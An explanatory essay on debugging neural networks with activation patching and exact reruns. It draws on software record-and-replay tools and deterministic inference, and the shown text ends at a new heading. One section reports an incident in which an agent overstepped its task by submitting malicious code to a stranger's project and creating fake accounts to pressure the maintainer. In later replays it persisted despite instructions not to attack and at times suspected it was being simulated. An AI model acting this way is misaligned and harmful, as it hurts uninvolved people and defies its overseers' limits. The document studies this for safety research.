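# Debugging neural networks by editing activations during exact reruns

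## Failures, causes and the parts of a network that can be edited

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the steps a trained network follows from input to answer, so when the answer is wrong there is no line of code to look up. However, researchers can rerun the network on the same input, change one of the numbers it computes along the way, and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching, the best-known method of this sort, takes the replacement number from a run on a different input. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Software engineers were running similar experiments on ordinary programs in the early 2000s, and their work provides a clear vocabulary for failures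 and causes.

### How a failure comes about in software

In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) breaks a failure down into four steps. First, a programmer writes a defect into the code. Second, some input makes the program execute the defect. Third, the defect corrupts part of the program's state, which is the set of values it holds in memory at that moment. Zeller calls the corrupted part an infection. Fourth, the program computes new values from the corrupted ones, spreading the infection until it produces a visible error, which is the failure.

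Suppose a programmer writes a function to return the largest number in a list, but mistakenly starts the running maximum at 0. On the list 3, 7, the function still returns 7 because the 3 overwrites the 0. On the list −3, −7, neither number overwrites the 0, so the function returns 0, which is not in the list. The defective code runs both times but causes a failure only on the second list. Passing tests therefore never prove that a program is free of defects, although every failure does lead back to a corrupted state, and from there to a defect.

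Zeller uses the common definition of a cause as an event that comes before another event and without which the other would not have occurred. This is too broad on its own, because it makes electricity a cause of the program's failure. Zeller therefore narrows it with the idea of the closest possible world. The actual cause is the smallest difference between the run that failed and the most similar run that would not have. In the list example, the closest harmless state is one where the running maximum holds −3 after the first comparison and everything else is the same. It also follows that people can call something the cause only after they have altered it and seen the failure disappear.

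One can look for this smallest difference in the input, the state or the code. These three categories carry over fairly well to neural networks. The input keeps its role, the weights take the place of the code, and the activations, which are the values the network computes during a run, take the place of the state.

The notion of an error carries over less well, and a cause is not always an error. Zeller gives the example of a virus that arrives by e-mail. Its code causes the infection, but the message breaks no rule, because an e-mail is allowed to contain anything. Calling a value wrong requires a specification of the right one. The programmer who inspects the running maximum knows what it should hold, but nobody has a list of correct values for the inside of a trained network. An experiment can therefore show that an activation caused a bad answer without showing whether the activation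 was itself a mistake.

### One forward pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's forward pass, which is one computation from input to output, in a way that suits editing activations during exact reruns.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

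Two types of layer alternate. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions, and consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position *i*, a head computes what share of attention to give to each position *j* up to that point. It then takes a vector from the stream at each of those positions, averages the vectors according to the shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at *i*. In symbols, the head adds

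W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at position *j*, A_ij is the share of attention, and W_V and W_O are matrices of weights. The outputs of the heads simply add up, so an experimenter can take away or replace what one head contributes without touching the others in its layer.

After the last layer (GPT-3 has 96), a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. To produce longer text, the model appends a token and computes again.

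All the intermediate values sit in ordinary computer memory, and software libraries give routine access to them. The library TransformerLens puts a named marker at each point of interest in the pass. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the marker normally returns its input unchanged, but the user can attach a function, called a hook, that saves, modifies or replaces the activation. In one of its examples, a single line of code sets the result of one attention head to zero, and the rest of the pass continues from that zero. Removing a component's information in this or a similar way is called ablation. A component is any part of the network whose activation one can edit: a layer, a head, or a direction in a layer's output.

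| Point in the forward pass | What one can read there | What overwriting it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | One vector per token | The input, as far as all later layers are concerned |
| Attention pattern of a head | The shares A_ij | Where the head gets its information |
| Result of a head | The vector it adds at a position | What that head contributes there |
| Output of an MLP layer | The vector it adds at a position | What that layer contributes there |
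| Residual stream after a layer | The running sum at a position | Everything that later layers can read at that position |
| Logits | One score per possible next token | The answer itself, which explains nothing |

Overwriting an activation affects only the computation that comes after it. If an early attention head has already copied a fact from one token to another, replacing the residual stream at the original token at a later layer does not remove the copy.

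### Setting a value and observing it

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what such an edit does. It treats a network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Any variable that depends on the edited one is then computed using the constant.

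A tiny network shows how editing an activation differs from observing it. The network takes an input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and copies it into two activations, *a* and *b*. Its output is *y* = *a*. In ordinary runs, *a*, *b* and *y* are always equal, so observation alone can't reveal which activation determines the output. A probe, which is a small separate classifier trained to predict a property of the input from an activation, would recover *x* from *b* with perfect accuracy even though *b* has no effect on *y*. Editing the activations reveals the difference. When *x* = 1, setting *b* to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting *a* to 0 changes the output to 0 and leaves *b* at 1.

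A probe can decode information that the network itself doesn't use. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare a probe to a device that works out from the ripples on a pond which word, in block letters, was thrown in. The device may work very well even though the pond does nothing with the word. Their test for causation, taken from the philosopher James Woodward, is that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed. Activation patching is usually a little looser, because it lets later activations respond to the edit and so measures the effect of X along every route to the output.

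Real networks do carry information that they do not need. Ravichander and colleagues found this for sentence representations in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020): a network can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when its task does not call for them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, have a particularly clean case. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, to count up to ten black shapes on a blank background. It did so with 100% accuracy. They then paired images, for example one with two objects and the same image with one object removed, and copied activations from the run on one image into the run on the other. (Such matched runs go by the names of clean run and corrupted run.)

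In the last layers, a probe could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the activation of a patch containing an object, but copying that activation from the two-object run into the one-object run left the answer at 1. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the object in that patch was present in both images. The pattern held on 20 pairs of images, all in one small network. Part of the late-layer result may also follow from the architecture alone, because the classifier in the standard design reads only an extra token, the CLS token, so patch activations can't affect the answer after the last attention layer.

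A probe could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching the token at that depth did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the token at this stage, which would weaken the edit. If so, this resembles the run on 3, 7, where the next number erased the wrong 0.

In language models the separation is messier. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. They took an existing probe for truth and split the activations it reads into features, learned directions of which only a few are active at a time. They then removed different groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between True and False. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and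 the model's output flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the averages for the three groups were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, a smaller gap than the 27% suggests. The features that ranked high only for the probe therefore still had a small effect on the model's answers.

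Their experiment also supports Zeller's warning about causes and errors. Across 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The features were therefore a cause of the answers, but removing them did not make the model more accurate.

### Watching a run, repeating it, repeating it with a change

Three different operations are easy to confuse here. Watching a run means recording its activations, its output and whatever a probe can decode. This gives facts, and comparing the records of a good run and a bad run reveals anomalies, which are often excellent hints. In the tiny network, watching shows that *b* was 1 whenever the output was 1, which is true but misleading.

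Repeating the run without any edits is the control for every later experiment. If the output can differ between two supposedly identical runs, a difference that appears after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit. Zeller even says that without determinism there is no way to prove causality. An ordinary program may depend on the clock, the keyboard or the order in which its threads run, and programmers use record-and-replay tools to log these and feed them back.

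The experiment is to repeat the run with one value changed and check whether the output differs from the original run's. Everything upstream of the change stays the same. Zeller's automated searches for the cause of a crash consist of many such runs.

### The white-box argument and the reply to it

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used this kind of access in an argument about AI safety. Belrose called neural networks "white boxes" because we have "full read-write access to their internals", and contrasted them with brains, where scans pick up only coarse traces of neural activity and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Developers can read every value in a network. They can also calculate which way to adjust each weight to improve the network's behaviour, which is how training works.

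In a later essay, *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that researchers can reset an AI's memories for each experiment, which makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and keeps the AI from adapting to them (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Geiger and colleagues are similarly optimistic, because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

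Brains, weather and economies are not software, so comparing networks with them does not show that read and write access makes networks easier to test than ordinary programs. Belrose does not make that stronger claim, and counts networks as a special type of computer program. Zeller had claimed much the same access for programs twenty years earlier, describing their execution, given the right means, as "under total control and totally deterministic". The stronger claim would require some further difference between networks and programs, and one candidate is the regularity of their state. Zeller shows a single state of the GNU C compiler with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, and the structure of a program's state can change from run to run. The residual stream has the same number of entries at each position whatever the input, so a vector from one run always fits into the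 same place in another.

Byrnes's main objection is that being able to inspect a network does not mean understanding it. Byrnes accepts that anyone who trains a language model can look at all of its weights and activations. But if the model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably say why quite soon, and people who work on the Linux kernel can often explain its behaviour in minutes. On this comparison ordinary programs are easier to debug, although Byrnes grants that some software bugs take person-years to understand, and adds that these make good stories partly because they are so rare.

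Supporters of intervention describe the same gap. Geiger and colleagues write that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, namely its vectors and weights, but that these facts give people no understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. Millière and Buckner think even a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context.

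It may not take decades. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's post, expected a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than ten years. Byrnes also doubted that the experiments would stay reproducible. Today's language models keep their weights fixed while they work, but an AI that kept learning would be a slightly different system after every task, so earlier results might no longer apply to it. Belrose replied in the same thread that experimenters can include the learning in the experiment and roll the system back to a previous state whenever they choose.

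## Repeating a run exactly, in programs and in networks

Rolling a system back to an earlier state helps only if the second run matches the first. Neural networks have fewer sources of variation between runs than ordinary programs, but theirs are less obvious.

### How rr repeats a program

rr is a free debugging tool for Linux that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A programmer runs a program under rr until it fails and can then replay that same failing run any number of times. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain how it works. Processors are mostly deterministic: from the same memory contents and the same instructions, they compute the same values. rr therefore draws a boundary around the program and logs only what crosses it, plus the few things inside that vary by themselves. The replay recomputes the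 rest.

rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system. To read a file or receive data from a network, a program has to make a system call to the operating system. During recording, rr lets the call run and logs what it writes to the program's memory and registers (small storage slots in the processor). During replay, rr usually runs the program up to the call instruction, skips it and writes the logged values into place.

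Signals are harder to repeat. A signal is an interruption, from a timer for example, that can arrive between any two instructions, and the replay has to deliver it at exactly the same point. The instruction counters on these processors are too unreliable to locate that point. If an instruction touches memory that isn't ready, the processor restarts it and counts it twice. O'Callahan and colleagues found only one counter on modern Intel chips that gave the same count every time. It counts conditional branches, the places where a program takes one of two paths. rr logs this count together with the registers, and in practice the combination almost always identifies a single point in the run.

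That leaves threads, the parts of a program that can run at the same time on different processor cores. If two threads use the same memory, the result may depend on which one reaches it first. rr runs only one thread at a time and logs each switch. This is simple, but it greatly slows programs that keep many cores busy.

For programs with little parallelism, recording and replaying each take less than twice the normal time. The project reports that recording some Firefox test suites takes only 1.2 times as long as running them normally.

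A replay can still go wrong if rr has missed a source of variation. *How To Track Down Divergence Bugs In rr* (O'Callahan, 2016), written by the tool's lead developer, describes how rr detects this. At most of the events it logs, rr saves the registers, the address of the current instruction and the branch count, and the replay must reproduce all of them. In one failed replay, a register held 0 where the recording had 255. The branch counts agreed at 4,473,519,809, so the program had almost certainly taken the same path but carried a wrong value. A wrong value in memory can go undetected for longer, so rr can also log checksums of memory and compare them.

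### What a network needs instead

rr is not much use for a large network, because such networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU can write to memory it shares with the program without rr seeing it, so rr turns off the program's direct access to the GPU.

A forward pass needs far less logging than a program does because it doesn't read a clock or wait for keyboard input. Repeating it requires the same weights and the same input tokens, including any hidden instructions and formatting that the software put around the user's text. If the model is generating text, the sampling seed is also needed, because software normally turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random, and the seed fixes the draws. No seed is needed at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest logit, or in an experiment that only reads the logits of a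 single pass.

The last requirement is identical arithmetic. A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Two kernels can compute the same sum and get slightly different answers, because computers round after each step.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The logit of token A is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04, and the logit of token B is 10.1. If the computer starts from 10.0 and adds the first contribution, it gets 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The same happens with the other three, so A ends at 10.0 and B wins. If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, then 10.16, which rounds to 10.2, and A wins. The exact sum is 10.16, so the second order gives the right winner here, but neither order is a mistake in the program.

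The number formats computers use keep more digits or fewer, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example with four positive numbers and their negatives, which add up to exactly zero. Adding these eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results, all tiny.

### Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

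Thinking Machines found that, despite a popular explanation, language models' results do not vary between runs because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Some GPU operations do add numbers in whatever order the cores' results arrive, but the forward pass typically contains none of them. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

The order of addition can change depending on how many requests other users send. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together as a batch. A large batch has enough work for each core to add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so a kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of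 requests would give the same results, but a user sending a single request doesn't control which other requests are in the set.

Thinking Machines showed this with one matrix multiplication. The company multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row should have been mathematically identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. That difference is small relative to the individual products in the sum, which reached about a million.

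The company then asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, for 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

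Rounding has no visible effect while one token is well ahead of the rest, but it can change which token is chosen at a near tie. Every later token then depends on a different text, so comparing long generated texts is a poor way to debug. If "Queens" becomes "New York City" after an activation is edited, the cause may be the edit or a different batch size, which can change the rounding. It is much safer to compare the logits just before the texts diverge, because rounding usually changes them only a little.

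Kernels whose results don't depend on the batch are called batch-invariant. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines divided up the work the same way for every batch size, which gave about 80% of the speed of a standard library. Attention was harder because the length of the text also varies. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier positions into four groups of 250, but the number of groups depends on how busy the GPU is. The batch-invariant version uses groups of 256 regardless of load, with the remaining 232 positions in a smaller last group. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 42 seconds on the deterministic one, down from 55 before the company improved the attention kernel.

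### Deterministic serving in 2026

Deterministic modes spread quickly after that. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the one in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Over 50 trials of each test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one. vLLM, another popular serving program, adopted the same approach.

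Deterministic inference was slow. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports a case in which a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Patching needs it for those same purposes, and researchers can usually tolerate a slow run.

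Later systems got most of the speed back by keeping the fast kernels and controlling how they are used. Many of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) therefore pads batches to fixed shapes, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's geometry so that the stock kernels give identical bits. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the few batch-dependent values that the serving program uses to choose a kernel. In November tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Qwen model, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long with *Detent* as on a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long with the existing deterministic modes.

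Repeatable kernels alone don't guarantee an exact rerun, because the scheduler and the cache determine which tokens, positions and stored values the kernels receive (*Vosti*, 2026). If the scheduler passes on a different input, even a perfectly repeatable kernel will not repeat the original computation.

When researchers run a model on their own machine, other users' requests can't change the batch, but the researchers can easily change it themselves. If they run the original input alone and then fifty edited versions together, the batch size changes along with the edit. A better control is to run an unedited copy in a batch of the same shape.

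The cache causes a similar problem. A model generating text normally processes one new token at a time and caches values for the earlier ones, but a researcher who investigates the text afterwards will often feed in the whole transcript at once. Ordinary kernels don't guarantee the same arithmetic in both cases, so the same tokens can produce slightly different activations from those in the run that failed. Thinking Machines had to make sure that the 1,000th token got the same arithmetic whether the cache held 999 tokens or none.

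### Inserting a run's own activations

There is a simple check to make before trusting any patching setup. Run the network on an input and save an activation. Then run it on the same input again, and insert the saved activation exactly where it came from. The output must not change. Write h(x) for the component's activation on input x, and f(x; h ← v) for the output when the experimenter sets that activation to v. The check is then

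f(x; h ← h(x)) = f(x)

With the same kernels and batch shape, the two sides should agree to the last bit. If the setup can't do this, the researcher can repeat the unedited run several times, measure how much the output varies, and ignore any patching effect of about that size or smaller.

The check catches mistakes in copying values from one run to another. Suppose a researcher saves the activation at the fifth token of a short prompt, then reruns the prompt in a batch with longer ones. Software often pads short prompts with blank tokens on the left. With three blanks, the fifth token moves to position eight, and position five holds the second token. A hook that still writes to position five gives the second token the fifth token's activation. The output changes by much more than rounding could explain, and the check fails. The researcher can find where an unexplained difference begins by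 comparing the two runs' saved activations layer by layer, much as rr compares registers at each logged event.

The check misses some mistakes. It passes if the hook never runs, because the output stays the same, or if the researcher saves from the wrong attention head and writes back to that same head. A second check catches the hook that never runs. The researcher takes two inputs of the same length and, at some layer, replaces the residual stream of one run with that of the other at every position. Later layers receive no other input, so the output must match the other run's.

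Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used a related check while studying why the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that its prompt forbids. For each layer, Rana calculated how likely the forbidden word would be if the model answered directly from the residual stream after that layer. After the last layer, this must equal the model's real output probability, and Rana confirmed that it did for every prompt. The main experiments used a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and Rana ran separate reference checks in a 32-bit format. The largest patching effect in the study changed the word's probability by 0.38, which is hard to attribute to rounding.

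Passing these checks shows only that the tooling works. Separate controls are needed to test whether it makes sense to insert an activation from another run.

### When the model acts on the world

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. These results play the same role as the results of system calls in rr. Anyone who has logged them all can repeat the run by feeding them back in order, even if a website has changed since. When several agents share files or send each other messages, the log has to cover all the agents and the order in which they acted. rr's developers likewise advise enlarging the recorded group when programs share memory with something outside the recording.

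This works only as long as the agent does what it did before. If an experiment makes it write a different command, the log has no result for that command. rr has the same limit. Its replay doesn't actually open files or contact other machines, so editing a program's state during a replay needs extra machinery. With an agent, the experimenter has to either let it act on the real world again or build a substitute for the real world.

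The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this choice after an incident in July 2026. It was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. AISI could not safely let the model try again on the live internet.

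In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, they made a summary of its work so far, like those agent software produces when a run gets too long for the model's input. They then edited the summary and let the model continue from it.

| | July run | October replays |
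|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, and other models for comparison |
| Record of earlier work | The run's own history | A summary, with misleading words such as "persona" replaced |
| Facts about the maintainer | What the agent had found and inferred | The same, plus 0 to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test |
| Results of commands | Live internet | Invented by a simulator, drawing on the July transcripts |
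| Repetitions | One run | 25 for each number of clarifications tested, up to 50 turns each |
| Activations | Not edited | Not edited |

The replays varied the number of clarifications and kept the task and the rest of the summary fixed. Even the replays with no clarifications did not repeat the July run exactly, because the summary already had more neutral wording and the simulator generated new results each time. The 25 repetitions partly make up for this by showing how often the model attacks from a given starting point, though they can't show what would have happened in July.

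Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, even though it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when the researchers asked it separately about the same situation. When they added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. So a lack of information about the maintainer doesn't explain why it continued.

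The simulator could have caused some of the behaviour, for example by inventing results that made the maintainer look like part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model, Opus 5, review the command results in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. It judged that the results pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, gave no evidence in 6 and supported a link in 1.

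A model may also notice that it is in a simulation. rr's developers assume that recorded programs won't try to interfere with the recording, but a language model can reason about whether its surroundings are real and act differently as a result. Mythos 5 considered whether its command results were simulated in 9% of the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often.

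All of these edits changed text, which in Zeller's terms is the input and not the state. They can therefore test which information affects the model's behavior, but they can't locate the part of the network that keeps the attack going. Someone with the model's weights and a complete log of its tokens could recompute the activations of the July run, apart from small rounding differences, and patch them. Patching would show how an edit changes the next command the model writes, but they would still need a simulator to see what the model does after that.

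## Changing a program's state in the middle of a run

Activation patching writes a value into a run and lets the run continue. Ordinary debuggers can do this too. In GDB, for example, a programmer can pause a program, type a command such as `set variable x = 3` and resume the program with the new value. After such an edit, a recording of the original run may no longer match the edited run. A value copied from one run may also make no sense in another.

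### Why an edit breaks a replay log

A replay can only supply recorded results, in their original order. Suppose a program reads the clock and then a file, so the log holds a time followed by the file's contents. If an edit makes the program read a different file first, the replay can't supply that file's contents, because the next entry in the log is a time and no entry holds the contents of the new file.

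An edit that adds no requests can still make the log stop matching the run. Recorders count instructions or branches to mark where a signal or a thread switch belongs, so one extra pass through a loop puts every later event in the wrong place. Honarmand and Torrellas point out in *Replay Debugging* that adding a single variable for debugging can move other data in memory, and a program that arranges its data by memory address then goes through that data in a different order.

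GDB's own recorder deletes everything recorded after the current point if a user changes a memory or register value during a replay, a developer explained on the GDB mailing list, hosted by Sourceware (2009). According to the GNU manual, a user can also stop the recorder partway through a replay, and the program becomes "live" at that earlier state. Resuming from an earlier state works well for a pure calculation, but badly if the program was communicating with a server that has since closed the connection.

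### Tools that protect the log and tools that bend it

Honarmand and Torrellas built a tool, rdb, that avoids the problem by forbidding edits to the program's state or instructions. The programmer can add debugging code that reads variables, calls functions, records data and prints results. A compiler separates this code from the original program, which stays unchanged, and gives the debugging code its own memory and its own copy of the standard library. The separate library is necessary because even calling the program's own print function would change some of the program's internal data.

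Honarmand and Torrellas evaluate rdb with one worked example, a crash in the calculator program bc. A first replay showed that bc crashed at a branch instruction. A second, with added printing, showed that the branch needed a value from a stack that was empty. A third printed the user's input, which contained a `for` loop with no condition. bc should treat a missing condition as true, but it had left out the instruction that puts "true" on the stack. rdb can't test a fix for this bug against the same log, because the fix changes the program. Honarmand and Torrellas accept this as a fundamental limitation of exact replay. rdb therefore allows the equivalent of probing a network's activations, but not of patching them.

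rr allows a short departure from the recording. Barrett (2021), in the patch proposal *gdb: replay diversion support*, describes what happens when a programmer asks GDB to call one of the program's functions during a replay. rr clones the process together with the state of the replay, runs the call in the clone, and destroys the clone when the programmer continues. Any change to memory disappears with it. A programmer can therefore find out what a function would return, but not how the rest of the recorded run would have gone with a different value. At the time, rr had to guess when GDB was about to make such a call, which Barrett calls a continuing source of bugs.

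Dora, described by Viennot, Nair and Nieh in *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation*, replays a recording with a modified version of the program. It compares each system call the new version makes with the next one in the log. If they match, the program gets the recorded result. If they don't, the new version has either added a call or dropped some of the old ones. Dora executes an added call and records it. To choose between the two explanations, it gives each candidate replay −3 for every match and +1 for every addition or deletion, and continues with the one that scores lowest.

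In one example using Dora, a program prints the current time on the screen, and a modified version writes it to a file. The modified version makes five system calls that are not in the log and omits two that are in the log. It still requests the time, and Dora supplies the time from the original run.

Viennot and colleagues tested 32 changes to nine applications, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database, and Dora found a suitable replay for each. Recording slowed the applications by less than 10%. Dora failed when the researchers started from a slightly older version of Apache, because a change to Apache's core library had rearranged the memory that its processes share. It also fails when a change alters what later data mean. For example, if a patch blocks an attack that had added a row to a database, every later row gets a different number from the one in the log.

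*R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) covers only web applications that keep all their shared data in a database. The tool records each user's request and the order and overlap of the database transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that succeed or fail together. Developers can then change the code, restore an old copy of the database and run the old requests again. R3 preserves the order and overlap of the transactions where it can and lets the new code compute the rest, without looking for a match with the old results.

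One of their three case studies is a bug in Moodle, an education platform, that could subscribe a user to the same forum twice when two requests arrived at nearly the same time. Moodle's developers took three months to debug this and release a fix. Their first idea was to merge the check and the subscription into one transaction. Li and colleagues ran recorded requests through that version, and the bug could still occur. The Moodle developers had also discovered this before they settled on a rule against duplicate entries. Rerunning a recorded workload with corrected code took 0.11 to 0.78 times as long as the original, partly because R3 skips unrelated requests. Recording slowed the simplest queries by up to 25% and complex transactions by less than 0.1%.

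R3 needs application code that gives the same result for the same input and database contents, and it can't reproduce calls to outside services unless repeating them is harmless. A rerun also can't show how users would have responded to a change, and better engineering wouldn't fix that. Li and colleagues imagine a shop that reruns its old orders with the price of an item doubled. The software can recalculate every bill, but some of those customers would not have bought the item.

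Li and colleagues also describe Reverb, an earlier tool and the closest of these to activation patching. It replays a web application up to a chosen point, lets the developer edit the code or data there, and then continues with the recorded order of events. It requires both the server and the client to run in a single thread.

### Searching a compiler's memory for the cause of a crash

With all these tools, the programmer has to think of the edit. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, automated that step too. He copied parts of one run's state into another run to find which part causes a failure, which makes the experiment the clearest software precedent for activation patching.

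The failing program was version 2.95.2 of GCC, the GNU C compiler. With optimisation on, it crashed while compiling a short function that contained the expression `z[0] + 1.0`. Without the characters "+1.0", the same function compiled normally. This gave Zeller a crashing run and a normal run on almost identical inputs.

Removing "+1.0" from the input does not fix the compiler, and GCC handles arithmetic in many places. Zeller therefore paused both runs at the same point and listed every difference between their memory. Copying all the differences from the failing run into the passing run should make it crash, and copying none should leave it working. The search for a smaller set of differences that still causes the crash is called delta debugging.

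The algorithm tracks two sets of differences, P and F. Adding P to the passing run does not cause the crash. Adding F, a larger set that contains all of P, does. At the start, P is empty and F contains every difference. The algorithm splits the differences that are in F but not in P into parts, starting with two. For a part D, it can test P with D added or F with D removed. If the program passes, the set just tested becomes the new P. If it crashes in the original way, that set becomes the new F. Either result leaves fewer differences that are in F but not in P.

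Suppose there are eight differences and only number 6 matters. Copying 1 to 4 has no effect, so these become P. Copying 1 to 6 causes the crash, so these become F. Copying 1 to 5 has no effect, which leaves only number 6. The search took three tests, which is log₂ 8. In general, *n* differences need about log₂ *n* tests if every test gives a clear result.

Zeller counted a test as a failure only if GCC crashed at the same instruction, reached through the same chain of function calls, as in the original crash. A test passed if GCC finished normally. Any other outcome, such as a different crash or an unfamiliar error message, was "unresolved" because it gave no information about the original crash. When all the tests at one level are unresolved, the algorithm divides the differences into smaller parts, which keeps each test closer to one of the original runs. It stops when one difference is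 left, or when testing each remaining difference alone gives an unresolved result. In the worst case, the search takes *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* differences.

A pointer holds the memory address of another piece of data, and an address from the failing run is usually useless in the passing run, so copying a pointer directly would crash the compiler at once. Zeller's tool, HOWCOME, therefore mapped each run's memory, with every variable as a node and every pointer as a link, and compared the two maps. If the failing run's list has an extra element 15 and the passing run's has an extra element 20, the differences are "insert 15" and "delete 20". HOWCOME could make either change on its own, using ordinary GDB commands to create new elements and adjust the links.

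Zeller compared the runs at three points. At the start, the only difference was the name of the input file. In the middle, when GCC was about to optimise its internal version of the function, 871 of roughly 43,000 variables differed. HOWCOME first copied 436 of these differences, and GCC immediately stopped with an error message about inconsistent state. Copying the other half also failed. HOWCOME had to try smaller groups before GCC would run normally, but after 44 tests it had narrowed the differences to one, a node representing an addition in the tree that GCC uses to store code. The search would have taken about 10 tests if every result had been clear, and about 761,000 in the worst case.

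Just before the crash, there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests narrowed them to one pointer. This pointer linked part of the tree back to itself, so a function meant to walk down the tree looped until GCC crashed. The full chain ran from "+1.0" in the input to an addition node, then to the loop in the tree, then to the crash.

The addition node was correct because the input called for it, but the loop was an error because a tree should never contain one. A person has to make this judgement, and Zeller used it to narrow the fault to seven lines of code. Those lines rewrote (*a* + *b*) × *c* as *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*, but made both occurrences of *c* refer to the same object in memory. The next version of GCC fixed the bug by making a separate copy of *c*.

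It was surprising that GCC tolerated so much interference. Zeller's explanation is that the copied values came from a consistent state, so they had a reasonable chance of fitting together, and that the test filtered out the cases where they did not. The method has several limits, which Zeller sets out:

- It needs a comparable run that passes, and it can only find causes that differ between the two runs.
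- Its result applies to one failing run, and it finds one cause even if there are several.
- It misses differences outside the program's memory. Both runs may refer to an open file by the same number when the files are different.
- It may need many tests only to find that a large difference can't be narrowed. Zeller expects this where much of the state decides the outcome, as in numerical and cryptographic programs.

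### When copying one variable creates new behaviour

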